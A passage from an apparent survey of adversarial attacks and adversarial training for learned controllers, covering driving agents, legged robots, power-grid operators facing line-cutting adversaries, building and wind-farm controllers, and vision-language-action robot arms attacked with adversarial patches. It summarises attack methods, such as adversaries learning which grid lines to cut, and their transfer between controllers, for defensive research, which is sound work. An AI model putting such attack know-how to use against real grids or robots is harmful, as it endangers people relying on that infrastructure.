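Without an attack, both new controllers succeed no less often than the originals, but they are slower. IGCARL is 4% slower than SAC, and CARRL is 15% slower than PPO. At an attack radius of 0.01, SAC succeeds 99.2% of the time and IGCARL 96.0%, so IGCARL's defence is useful only against larger attacks. CARRL's defence is also limited, and its success rate falls to 61.3% at a radius of 0.07.

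Some of these figures are too favourable. IGCARL does better at a radius of 0.05 than at 0.03, although an attacker with the larger radius can use every perturbation available at the smaller one. This is a warning sign of a weak attack. If both tests used the same trained controller, its worst-case success at 0.05 is at most 74.5%. That upper bound is still far above the undefended SAC controller's 6.5%.

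Some of CARRL's robustness may come from caution alone. When Wei and colleagues attacked it at every step, CARRL had fewer collisions than a version trained against such constant attacks, but it completed slightly fewer turns, so more cars neither crashed nor finished the turn. Comparing CARRL with a controller that drives slowly regardless of its inputs would show how much caution contributes, but neither study includes one.

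Comparisons between studies are also unreliable. DARRL completes 98.5% of clean turns in one study and 81.7% in the other, even though the same research group ran both in the same simulator. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) recommends a standard leaderboard for attacks on driving controllers, which would at least make the attacks comparable.

Adversarial training can even improve clean driving when the attacker controls other cars instead of the sensors. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports that a controller trained only on replays of recorded traffic crashed in 18.7% of normal scenarios and 40.3% of hostile ones, the worst overall result in the comparison. Training with generated hostile traffic lowered the crash rate, and worked better when the generator produced only situations the controller could escape. In hostile traffic, the sensors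 report the dangerous car correctly, so the controller can learn to avoid it without learning to rely less on its sensors.

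## Four-legged robots and disturbances by force

Like the hostile traffic just described, an adversary that pushes a robot or alters its motor commands leaves the sensor readings correct. Several studies report that training against such adversaries increases robustness with little or no loss of clean performance. To interpret these gains, readers need to know whether the researchers also trained new adversaries against the finished controller, because the adversary used in training only repeats attacks that the controller has already met.

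### A second player that pushes

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) designed RARL, short for *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, to train controllers that still work when the real robot differs from the simulated one. They treated such differences as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force on the foot against the direction of motion. A learned adversary pushes the simulated robot, so there is no need to list every property that might differ. The controller and the adversary both see the true state. The objective is the max-min return from the opening section, with the adversary's forces as the perturbations. RARL updates one network while holding the other fixed, then switches, as ATLA later did with false readings.

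The designer decides where the forces act and how large they can be. The adversary pushes the foot in Hopper, both feet in Walker2d, and the torso and both feet in HalfCheetah. Hopper's adversary learned to push against the motion while the robot was in the air and to lift the foot while it was on the ground, which reduces friction. If the adversary is too strong, the robot cannot do its task and learning becomes unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that RARL's adversary can learn faster than the controller, which also causes excessive disturbances and unstable training.

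Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers per robot with each method. The table gives the clean return of the best one.

| Training | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Hopper | Swimmer | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5,093 | 5,418 | 3,614 | 358 | 1,000 |
| RARL | 5,444 | 5,854 | 3,590 | 354 | 1,000 |

The largest loss in clean performance was about 1%, on Swimmer. The average over all 50 controllers was higher with RARL on every robot except the pendulum, where the two methods performed about equally.

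They then changed the mass and friction without retraining the controllers. When the friction differed from training, the returns of the plain controllers fell sharply and those of the RARL controllers fell less. RARL also did better with altered masses, and with most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Hopper and Walker2d, the adversary had pushed only the feet in training, but the test changed the mass of the torso, so the robustness carried over to a new kind of disturbance.

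Finally, the team trained a new adversary against each finished controller, both plain and RARL. The RARL controllers again earned more reward. This is good evidence of robustness to pushes at the same points on the body, but it doesn't cover pushes elsewhere.

### Replacing the action or mixing in a hostile one

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the motor commands. They defined two models, each with a strength α between 0 and 1:

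- **Replacement:** with probability α, the robot carries out the adversary's action instead of the controller's. This resembles a sudden push.
- **Mixing:** at every step the robot carries out (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the controller's action and ā is the adversary's. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight.

Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy is always optimal under replacement, but the best policy under mixing may have to choose actions at random. A constructed example shows why. A robot has to steer around an obstacle straight ahead, and α is 0.1. The robot chooses an action between −1 (hard left) and 1 (hard right). Its reward is the square of the action it carries out, since it can pass the obstacle on either side.

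Under replacement, a robot that always steers hard right earns a reward of 1 in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, the adversary steers straight ahead and the robot earns 0, so the average is 0.9. Under mixing, an adversary who knows that the robot will go right steers hard left, so the action becomes 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the reward is 0.8² = 0.64. If the robot instead picks its side by coin toss, the adversary doesn't know which way to pull, so its best choice is to steer straight ahead, and the robot earns 0.9² = 0.81.

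For the simulated robots, the team added an adversary network to DDPG. They chose the settings on Hopper, where replacement worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. With mixing, small changes in the settings could radically change the results. On most robots, both versions earned more reward than plain DDPG, even without disturbances. Replacement did worse than plain DDPG at balancing an inverted pendulum, possibly because an α suited to Hopper made the adversary too strong for that task.

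The main experiments tested these controllers with random actions and altered masses, but not with newly trained adversaries. The results therefore show that the controllers are robust to ordinary disturbances, but not how they perform in the worst case.

### A critic for the worst disturbance

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, supply a harder test. Their attacker may change each motor command by up to ε, on a scale from −1 to 1. The team adapts WocaR's worst-case critic so that its minimum runs over changes to the action itself:

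Q̲(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q̲(s′, π(s′) + δ) ]

PGD searches for the minimum. The controller then maximises a weighted sum of the ordinary critic's estimate and the worst-case estimate. When the gradients of the two parts conflict, meaning they point more than 90 degrees apart, the algorithm removes from each the component that opposes the other. Nie and colleagues added this method to TD3, an improved version of DDPG, and called the result OA-TD3.

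The table shows the clean return, then the lowest return under four attacks. The strongest attack was always the one guided by a worst-case critic, which the team trained from scratch for each controller. For Tessler and colleagues' two models, the table shows the better figure in each case. The radius is 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the other robots.

| Training | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
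|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 5,548 / 719 | 3,953 / 740 | 3,155 / 621 | 9,745 / 2,941 |
| Random action noise | 5,330 / 2,130 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,887 / 778 | 11,167 / 2,902 |
| Replacement or mixing | 705 / 56 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 2,865 / 806 | 1,461 / 676 |
| OA-TD3 | 6,228 / 2,853 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 3,618 / 914 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

OA-TD3 has the highest return in every column, with and without an attack, but the strongest attack still removes between 54% and 75% of its clean return. On Ant, Walker2d and Hopper, training with random noise gives more than half of OA-TD3's gain under attack, and on HalfCheetah the gain is smaller than the spread between runs. Training on Walker2d takes 5.4 hours with OA-TD3, compared with 1.9 hours for the same number of steps with TD3.

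The results for replacement and mixing contradict those of Tessler and colleagues, who found that these methods improved clean performance on most robots. In the tests by Nie and colleagues, the methods lose 87% of the clean return on Ant and 85% on HalfCheetah. These tests used the recommended settings, which came from Hopper, where the loss is only 9%, so the settings may transfer badly to other robots. TD3 is also a stronger baseline than the DDPG that Tessler and colleagues used in 2019.

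Nie and colleagues also attacked the Walker2d controllers, trained at a radius of 0.2, with weaker and stronger disturbances.

| Test radius | Plain TD3, random noise | OA-TD3, random noise | Plain TD3, strongest attack | OA-TD3, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,947 | 4,755 | 2,492 | 4,099 |
| 0.2 | 3,925 | 4,713 | 740 | 1,172 |
| 0.3 | 3,764 | 4,547 | 359 | 827 |
| 0.4 | 3,465 | 4,462 | 95 | 351 |

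Under the strongest attack, OA-TD3 keeps 87% of its clean return at half the training radius but only 25% at the full training radius. Random noise of twice the training radius reduces its return by only 6%. Testing with fresh critics is fairer than reusing an attacker from training, but these critics have the same design as the one in OA-TD3, so a different kind of adversary might do more damage.

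### Steering a robot to the attacker's goal

An attacker may want to control where a robot goes, not only lower its return. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained adversaries to divert simulated wheeled robots from their goal to a different place by adding to their motor commands. The most effective adversaries saw only those commands and the distance to the attacker's goal. In the simpler of two environments, they steered the robot to the attacker's goal 11.1 times per episode, compared with 6.2 times for adversaries that also saw the controller's inputs. Lee and colleagues suspect that the extra inputs only made learning harder.

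They tried three ways of training a controller against such an adversary. Training both networks from scratch failed, and so did training a new controller against an already trained adversary. Only further training of a competent controller worked. As with the walking robots, the attacks may have been too strong for an untrained controller to learn. The table shows the average number of goals per 1,000-step episode, with the two goals at least 0.5 units apart.

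| Controller | Attacker's goals, under attack | Own goals, under attack | Own goals, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 10.8 | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| After adversarial training | 6.0 | 5.7 | 9.4 |

The attacker's successes fell by 44%, and performance without attacks fell by 18%. By the break-even rule used for the walking robots, this training raises the average number of goals reached if attacks occur in more than about 30% of episodes.

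The averages hide large differences between the five controllers. After adversarial training, new adversaries had difficulty diverting three of the controllers, so the gain for those three was more than adaptation to one opponent. The other two controllers remained vulnerable to new adversaries.

These three controllers also chose the largest possible commands, −1 or 1, much more often than before. Among 20 controllers without adversarial training, those that often used these extremes were also harder to divert. This is probably because an attacker can easily reverse a weak command but can only weaken a strong one. Defences against false readings instead make the controller's response smoother. Constant switching between extremes would wear out a real machine, and the clean score in the simulation doesn't account for that wear.

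### Making a four-legged robot fall

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) moved from simplified robots to ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms. One of the controllers they attacked, developed by Miki and colleagues, had already guided a robot through real tunnels in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition that its team won. The controller has a memory and receives joint readings, an estimate of the body's orientation and a scan of the terrain.

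The adversary is a network trained by reinforcement learning, with three means of attack:

- **Commands:** it sets the walking speed the robot should follow, up to 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways, and a turning rate up to 0.5 radians per second.
- **Observations:** it adds an error of up to 3 degrees to the estimated orientation. Natural errors came close to this on a flat indoor floor.
- **Pushes:** it applies forces of up to 15 newtons to the feet, which imitate slipping and stumbling.

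An attack can change by at most a tenth of its maximum in each 0.02-second step. A penalty on the adversary's weights also keeps its output smooth, because real errors rarely jump from one extreme to the other.

The adversary loses reward for every step the robot stays upright and gains reward for tilting it, shaking it or overloading its joints. When Shi and colleagues instead gave the adversary the negative of the controller's reward, as Pinto and colleagues had done, it failed to make the robot fall. The controller's reward mostly measures how well the robot follows commands, so the adversary can score well by making the robot walk badly without making it fall.

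In simulation, none of the three types of attack toppled the Miki controller alone, but any two together did. The team tested commands and orientation errors together on the real robot, walking on flat ground. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, and they stopped the test just before it fell. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, it stayed up. The simulation gave the same results. They didn't try the learned pushes on the real robot because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately.

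Random testing would have missed such weaknesses. Shi and colleagues tested a simpler controller in simulation by pushing the robot in four standard ways, with forces of up to 100 newtons per axis, about a fifth of its weight. The robot never fell in 1,000 trials, but a learned adversary with the same force limit toppled it every time. They invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack this controller by joystick for five minutes each, and only three succeeded. Learned attacks on commands and orientation also toppled a robot run by a conventional controller that plans with a physical model, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks.

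### Fine-tuning on the attacks

The team trained the Miki controller further in simulation to make it more robust, with a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept this chance low because too many attacks can make a controller overcautious. They then trained a new adversary, which could not topple the fine-tuned controller. Further adversaries failed even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, in simulation and on the real robot, while an operator gave the robot additional pushes. The original controller quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard and on a mattress, while the fine-tuned one recovered.

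Clean walking hardly changed. The table shows the difference that fine-tuning made, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Terrain | Speed error (m/s) | Average joint torque (Nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.002 | +0.42 |
| Rough | −0.006 | −1.76 |
| Stairs | +0.008 | +0.26 |
| Random stones | +0.006 | −0.26 |

The largest increase in speed error is less than 2% of a 0.5 m/s command. The low share of attacks may partly explain why the increase is so small. The joint readings and the memory may also let the controller detect a small orientation error without ignoring the estimate altogether.

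### The smallest force that topples the robot

Shi and colleagues also used learned attacks to measure robustness in newtons. They compared three controllers in simulation. One trained without random pushes, and another with random pushes of up to 100 newtons, a form of domain randomisation, the usual way to prepare a robot for conditions outside the simulator. The third was the second after fine-tuning on learned attacks. The measurement has three steps:

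1. Train a new adversary against the controller, varying the force limit at random and including the limit in the adversary's input.
2. Lower the limit until the controller stays up.
3. Record the smallest limit at which it still fell, separately for each terrain.

The controller trained without random pushes fell at the smallest forces. Training with random pushes raised the force needed to topple the robot, and fine-tuning raised it further, with a clear benefit on uneven ground. This force is easier to interpret than a return, but like any score measured under attack, it is only an upper bound on robustness. Each adversary usually learns only one tactic, so training several adversaries would give a more reliable figure.

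Another of their experiments shows how easily one adversary can miss a weakness. They trained a controller with random pushes mainly from the front and back. The first adversary toppled it by pushing towards one side, and fine-tuning made it more robust in that direction. The controller would then have looked robust if tested only against the first adversary, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing towards the other side. Only another round of fine-tuning protected it in both directions.

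## Controllers of electricity grids

Cutting a power line, like pushing a robot, disturbs the physical system but leaves the controller's readings correct. Researchers have studied this attack mainly in Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE launched in 2019. Contestants train their controllers in a simulator, Grid2Op, because a controller cannot learn by trial and error on a physical network, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out.

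### Rerouting power before lines trip

Electricity divides among all the available paths, so an operator cannot send it down a chosen line and instead steers it by changing the paths. Each substation in Grid2Op has two busbars, which are conductors that join whatever connects to them. Moving a line from one busbar to the other changes the flows across the network. The controller can also switch lines on and off and, in the larger competitions, adjust the output of generators.

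The simulator advances in five-minute steps. In the settings used in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero, 2025), a line trips after three consecutive steps above its thermal limit and stays out of service for an hour. The other lines then carry its power. The episode ends if the grid collapses or any consumer loses supply.

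Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 50 megawatts, bring 120 megawatts to a city, so each carries 40. If an attacker cuts one, the other two carry 60 each. Unless the controller acts, both trip after 15 minutes and the city loses power. A controller that reroutes 25 megawatts in that time lowers the load to 47.5 megawatts per line and prevents the blackout.

The 2019 grid had 20 lines and 5 generators, and the 2020 grid had 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). Two of the 2020 contests are relevant here, named after the conferences WCCI and NeurIPS. Only the NeurIPS contest included an opponent that cut lines. Scores run from −100 for an immediate blackout to 100, and a controller that does nothing scores 0.

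The strength of such an attack depends on which lines the adversary may cut, how often, and how well it chooses them. The NeurIPS opponent cut one line a day, for four hours. At the other extreme, the opponent in *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) acts at every step and targets all lines loaded above a threshold.

### Attacks on the winning controllers

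Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, attacked the KAIST-agent, winner of the WCCI contest, and the PARL-agent, winner of the NeurIPS contest. They used PPO to train an adversary on the negative of the controller's reward. The adversary observes the state of the grid and may cut one line every 50 steps. It can choose from about a sixth of the lines, excluding those whose loss causes an immediate blackout.

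They compared this adversary with two simpler ones, one that picks lines at random and one ("weighted random") that favours heavily loaded lines. Each cell gives the reward, then the number of steps survived out of 864 (three days). The PARL-agent's rewards are on a different scale.

| Adversary | KAIST, 14 substations | KAIST, 36 substations | PARL, 36 substations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 / 813 | 41.2 / 738 | 772,900 / 864 |
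| Random | 19.0 / 343 | −67.6 / 55 | 94,700 / 104 |
| Weighted random | 18.9 / 322 | −69.7 / 44 | 139,900 / 155 |
| Learned | −15.4 / 160 | −80.8 / 35 | 6,000 / 7 |

The PARL-agent had won a contest against a weighted random opponent that attacked once in 288 steps. When a similar opponent attacked every 50 steps, the PARL-agent survived for 155 steps on average, so its competition result did not predict its performance under more frequent attacks. The learned adversary, which chose better lines to cut, caused a blackout sooner, after about 35 minutes. Against the KAIST-agent on the larger grid, random cuts were almost as destructive as learned ones.

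Pan and colleagues then tested whether an adversary trained against one controller could defeat another. They added the NANYANG-agent, which had come third in the WCCI contest, and a baseline called D3QN, a variant of the DQN. They trained three adversaries against each controller. Every adversary attacked every controller three times, and the team kept the lowest score.

| Adversary trained against | Attack on KAIST | Attack on NANYANG | Attack on D3QN |
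|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 47.9 / 790 | 2.7 / 451 | −80.5 / 128 |
| KAIST | −81.7 / 18 | −64.9 / 98 | −91.2 / 27 |
| NANYANG | −49.2 / 118 | −50.6 / 186 | −92.2 / 27 |
| D3QN | −23.1 / 444 | −6.8 / 409 | −94.1 / 25 |

Attacks transfer well to other controllers if the adversary trained against a strong one. Pan and colleagues conclude that such an adversary learns which lines are critical to the grid, rather than the quirks of one controller, and that keeping a controller's code secret is therefore not a sufficient defence. The adversary trained against the KAIST-agent even did more damage to the NANYANG-agent than the one trained against the NANYANG-agent itself, whose attack was evidently not the strongest possible.

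### Training against a fixed adversary

Pan and colleagues first trained the KAIST-agent for 100 epochs without an adversary, then for another 100 epochs against one that no longer changed. Starting from random parameters made training difficult, as it did for the wheeled robots in the previous section. Pan and colleagues avoided RARL's method of alternately training the controller and the adversary because earlier work suggested that it converges slowly.

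The table shows how controllers trained against each adversary performed against the others on the larger grid. The team trained three controllers per row, tested each one three times and kept its lowest score.

| Adversary in training | No attack | Random | Weighted random | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 / 738 | −72.1 / 65 | −72.9 / 44 | −76.5 / 46 |
| Random | 42.2 / 746 | −60.2 / 102 | −51.4 / 141 | −85.7 / 24 |
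| Weighted random | 44.9 / 776 | −69.3 / 91 | −54.9 / 108 | −82.8 / 39 |
| Learned | 56.3 / 864 | −24.1 / 308 | −16.3 / 419 | −39.0 / 333 |

Training a controller against the learned adversary protects it against random cuts better than training on random cuts does. But controllers trained on random cuts do no better against the learned adversary than the original controller, and may do worse.

Training against the learned adversary also raised the clean reward from 41.2 to 56.3, and the controller completed all ten test scenarios without a blackout. The additional 100 epochs probably don't explain the gain, since the controllers trained on random cuts improved by less than four points. Pan and colleagues attribute it to the harder situations that the learned adversary creates. But random cuts caused blackouts on this grid nearly as fast, so difficulty alone doesn't fully explain the gain.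 The learned adversary may also attack the same few critical lines repeatedly, which would give the controller more practice with each.

The defended controller still fails after 333 steps on average, or about 28 hours. Pan and colleagues appear to have tested it with the same adversary it was trained against. Shi and colleagues trained a new adversary against the finished controller of their four-legged robot, but Pan and colleagues report no such test, and a new adversary might lower their controller's score considerably.

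### One cut line, two outcomes

Pan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single attack on two versions of the KAIST-agent:

1. At step 0, the adversary cuts the line between substations 9 and 10.
2. At step 1, five minutes later, the adversarially trained controller has spread the load over other lines. Under the ordinary controller, the line between substations 4 and 5 is above its limit.
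3. By step 6, half an hour after the cut, the overload under the ordinary controller has spread to several lines. A blackout soon follows, while the other grid keeps running.

The same attack was therefore survivable, and the ordinary controller had time to respond. But it had rarely if ever practised the response, because such overloads seldom occur in training on an intact grid.

### The fixed opponent of the competition

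Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020), in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, describe the opponent they designed for the NeurIPS contest. It follows a fixed rule and learns nothing. Once in every 24 hours, at a random moment, it cuts one of ten lines. The probability of choosing line i is proportional to

ρᵢ/αᵢ

where ρᵢ is the line's current load as a share of its capacity and αᵢ is the average of that share over time. A line at its usual 80% has a weight of 1, but a line that has risen from its usual 30% to 45% has a weight of 1.5. The rule therefore often spares the most heavily loaded line. Omnes and colleagues accepted this because they also wanted the attacks to be spread evenly and hard to predict.

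Four controllers were run with and without the opponent. Three had entered the NeurIPS contest and could prepare for the opponent, and one had entered the WCCI contest.

| Controller | Contest | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | NeurIPS | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS | 64.0 | 52.4 |
| lujixiang | NeurIPS | 73.7 | 45.0 |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI | 58.2 | 19.1 |

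The NeurIPS controllers score higher in both columns, and the WCCI controller loses two thirds of its score when the opponent is present. But different teams built the controllers with different methods, so the opponent may not be the cause of the difference. Omnes and colleagues say that one strong WCCI controller is not enough for a firm conclusion.

Pan and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, in which only the training adversary varied. Training against a weighted random opponent raised the KAIST-agent's survival under that opponent from 44 to 108 steps, but did not protect it against the learned adversary. The attacks were nearly six times as frequent as in the competition, and training against a fixed opponent may help more when attacks are rare.

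Omnes and colleagues also measured how well each controller prepares for losing a line. At every step they simulated cutting each of the ten lines in turn and checked for overloads before the controller could respond. Their score gives 95% of the weight to the two lines with the worst results. The controller rl_agnet did best in almost every scenario, but binbinchen and lujixiang did no better than a simple baseline. Omnes and colleagues suspect that these two rely on repairing the grid after an attack, which works when lines fail one at a time and there are 15 minutes to react.

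Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of clean performance on a grid with five substations. They counted the training steps a PPO controller needed before it could reliably complete a scenario without attacks. On two scenarios held out of training, adding an opponent that cut lines during training lowered the average from 0.8–1.9 million steps to 0.1–0.7 million, depending on how the network represented the grid. Part of the gain may come from avoiding failed runs. For example, four runs of about 0.5 million steps and one that never succeeded would produce one of the averages reported without the opponent, 1.6 million steps with a standard deviation of 2.5 million.

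Even a small grid can be hard to defend. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO controllers facing an opponent on a 14-substation grid completed no episodes and survived about 5% of the steps.

### False readings in grids and buildings

An attacker can also falsify the controller's measurements instead of attacking the lines. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested this on a Grid2Op controller without adversarial training. Under random errors and a gradient attack, the controller mostly kept more than 90% of its reward and survival time. Under a learned adversary, it kept less than 30% of both. However, the gradient attack could change each reading by at most 10%, while the learned adversary could also replace readings with zero or a very large number. This freedom, rather than better timing,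 may explain some of the learned adversary's advantage.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) trained DQN-type controllers on such attacks. The controllers adjust solar inverters, batteries and other devices once an hour to keep voltages in a local distribution network within 5% of the nominal value. The attacker may shift each voltage reading by up to 10% of the nominal value. Attacks begin after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes, so that the controller first learns the ordinary task. The table gives the reward (higher is better) and the number of voltage violations in 50 simulated days.

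| Training | Clean reward | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | −23.34 / 3,000 | −19.96 / 5,437 |
| FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 / 0 | −10.35 / 257 |
| PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 / 0 | −8.49 / 0 |

Here too, training on the stronger attack protects against the weaker one more completely than the reverse. But which attack is stronger depends on the measure. FGSM lowered the ordinary controller's reward more, while PGD caused more violations. Both attacks target the controller's value estimates, which only approximate the real reward.

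Both kinds of adversarial training slightly improved the clean reward, but Chung and Zhang trained only one controller of each kind, so chance could explain the difference. The absence of violations is surprising, because the attacker can make a voltage at the lower limit look like one at the upper limit. The controller may have found device settings that are safe on most days regardless of the readings. A comparison with a fixed daily schedule would show how much of its robustness comes from such settings.

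In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) applied ATLA, the alternating method used for the walking robots, to a controller that decides when to charge and discharge a building's battery. Attacks worsened the ATLA controller's performance less than the ordinary controller's, but the ATLA controller used more electricity when there was no attack. It also used more in total under the milder attacks. Broda-Milian and colleagues do not generally recommend ATLA for this task.

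Restricting the controller's choice of actions reduced the effect of an attack with less loss of performance. An attack designed to escape detection raised electricity consumption by 10.4% of the building's uncontrolled consumption when a PPO controller could choose any charging rate, and by 2.5% of it when the controller had to choose among 20 fixed rates. Without an attack, the restricted controller performed almost as well as SAC, which can choose any rate.

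The most favourable recent result comes from wind farms, but it also carries the largest reservations. A turbine slows the wind for those behind it, and turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind can steer its wake past them. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for two simulated turbines against learned sensor errors in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. In its worst test, the best controller produced 7.9% more power than turbines that face the wind, while a controller trained on ordinary sensor noise produced 39% less.

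The best-performing method trained each new controller only against the latest adversary. Clean performance fell sharply in the early rounds and then recovered, so the result depends on which round's controller the engineer selects. Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. The 39% loss came partly from commands to turn the turbines so far that real machines would probably break. A fixed limit on the angle might have prevented much of this loss without adversarial training, but Quick and colleagues did not test one on the learned controllers.

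### What the simulations leave out

Grid2Op calculates a steady flow of power every five minutes. It does not model the seconds after a line trips, when voltage and frequency can swing and protective equipment may disconnect further lines. It also ends an episode as soon as one consumer loses supply, so a controller trained in it never learns to cut off a district to save the rest of the network, as a real operator can.

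The simulated attacks were also artificially restricted. Omnes and colleagues let their opponent cut only lines that also undergo scheduled maintenance, and Pan and colleagues excluded from attack the lines whose loss no controller could survive. A real storm or saboteur could bring down other lines. Both studies used a 36-substation section of a standard test grid, and a national network has far more substations.

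The other simulations are also incomplete. Quick and colleagues simulated wind without turbulence, and the building simulator does not model the surrounding grid, so it can't show whether many manipulated batteries would cause a blackout. Most of these tests also let the controller act alone. Tjhay and colleagues describe an arrangement for transmission grids in which the controller recommends an action and a human dispatcher decides whether to carry it out. The dispatcher might reject an absurd command, but would see the same false readings as the controller unless the control room had an independent source of data.

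## Robot arms run by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pre-trained network that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate". An image encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers called features, and a language encoder does the same for the instruction. A large language model then combines both sets of features and outputs the arm's next movements. A grid controller, by contrast, does one job on one network, and engineers can train it from scratch in a simulator.

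These models are hard to train adversarially because they are large. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) needed 114 hours on one graphics card to train SmolVLA, a small VLA, without searching for attacks. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, has 7 billion parameters. Defenders therefore fine-tune a trained model, or only its image encoder. Some clean up the camera images instead, but *Detect and Suppress* (2026) reports that compressing or blurring them gives limited protection.

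The training data are another difficulty. VLAs learn from recorded demonstrations, so the training algorithm cannot let the arm act under attack and learn from the resulting reward. One wrong movement can take the arm into a position that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are likely. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the chance of a mistake is 0.1% per step. The arm spends an average of 0.2 steps off course if it corrects every mistake at the next step, and about 19 if it never recovers.

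Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each. The usual score is the share of successful attempts over 50 runs of each task.

### Fine-tuning the image encoder

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) defended OpenVLA against adversarial patches, printable patterns that an attacker places in the camera's view. The patch covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, or 5% of its area. The attacker may choose any colours inside that square, so the attack is limited by area instead of by a radius ε.

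Their attack, EDPA, looks for the patch that most changes the image features and their match with the instruction. It needs access only to the encoders. The defence trains the image encoder E on such patches, with a frozen copy E₀ of the original encoder as its guide. For an image v and a patch δ, it minimises

½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v with δ) − E₀(v)‖²

The left-hand term preserves the features of clean images, and the right-hand term pulls the features of patched images towards them. Neither term needs a reward or an expert's action. Training repeats these steps 50,000 times:

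1. Draw 16 images from the demonstrations.
2. Improve the patch by one gradient step.
3. Update the encoder on the clean and patched images.
4. After every 1,000 rounds, replace the patch with random noise, so that the encoder does not adapt to a single pattern.

The table shows success rates in per cent before and after fine-tuning, calculated from the published failure rates. UPA and UADA are earlier attacks that target the arm's movements directly and need access to the whole model.

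| Suite | No patch | Random patch | EDPA | UPA | UADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9 / 82.1 | 65.2 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 60.6 | 0.9 / 53.4 | 1.1 / 34.6 |
| Object | 88.0 / 82.7 | 60.8 / 84.0 | 0.0 / 41.4 | 7.9 / 56.1 | 7.5 / 41.2 |
| Goal | 73.1 / 77.2 | 62.1 / 77.0 | 0.0 / 26.1 | 1.1 / 31.7 | 1.4 / 8.4 |
| Long | 51.9 / 51.0 | 25.1 / 49.8 | 0.0 / 8.8 | 0.4 / 13.3 | 0.4 / 2.6 |

Fine-tuning lowers clean success by only 1.5 points on average. Afterwards, a random patch does almost no harm, but average success is only 22% under UADA, the strongest attack on the defended model in every suite. Xu and colleagues worked only in simulation and do not state whether they computed new patches against the defended model.

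### A new attack on the same defence

In a VLA, attention weights determine how strongly each part of the image influences the arm's movements. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) designed an attack called AGSD that shifts these weights towards the patch. Their patches also cover 5% of the image.

Their defence, SARF, also fine-tunes only the image encoder and uses the original model as a guide. It keeps the model close to the original in its image features, the attention weights behind the movements, and the relations between features in the parts of the image that matter for the task. The table gives OpenVLA's success rate averaged over the four suites.

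| Encoder | Clean | EDPA | UADA | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned by Xu and colleagues' method | 73.3 | 34.2 | 21.7 | 3.4 |
| SARF | 76.5 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 71.4 |

The AGSD attack removes nearly all the robustness that the 2025 defence gained. The break-even rule used for the walking robots gives the share of attacked episodes above which a defence raises average success. For the 2025 defence, that share is 9% under EDPA and 51% under AGSD. For SARF, it is below 1% under either attack.

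Zhang, Yin and colleagues recomputed the AGSD patch against the SARF-defended model, which is a much better test than reusing an old patch. But the attack still targeted the attention weights, which SARF trains the encoder to hold steady. SARF may therefore look safest under AGSD, just as SA-PPO looked safest under the attack that shared its objective. When the team removed the attention term from SARF, success on Spatial under AGSD fell from 83.0% to 12.5%, so the defence depends heavily on that term. They leave adaptive attacks by other teams to future work.

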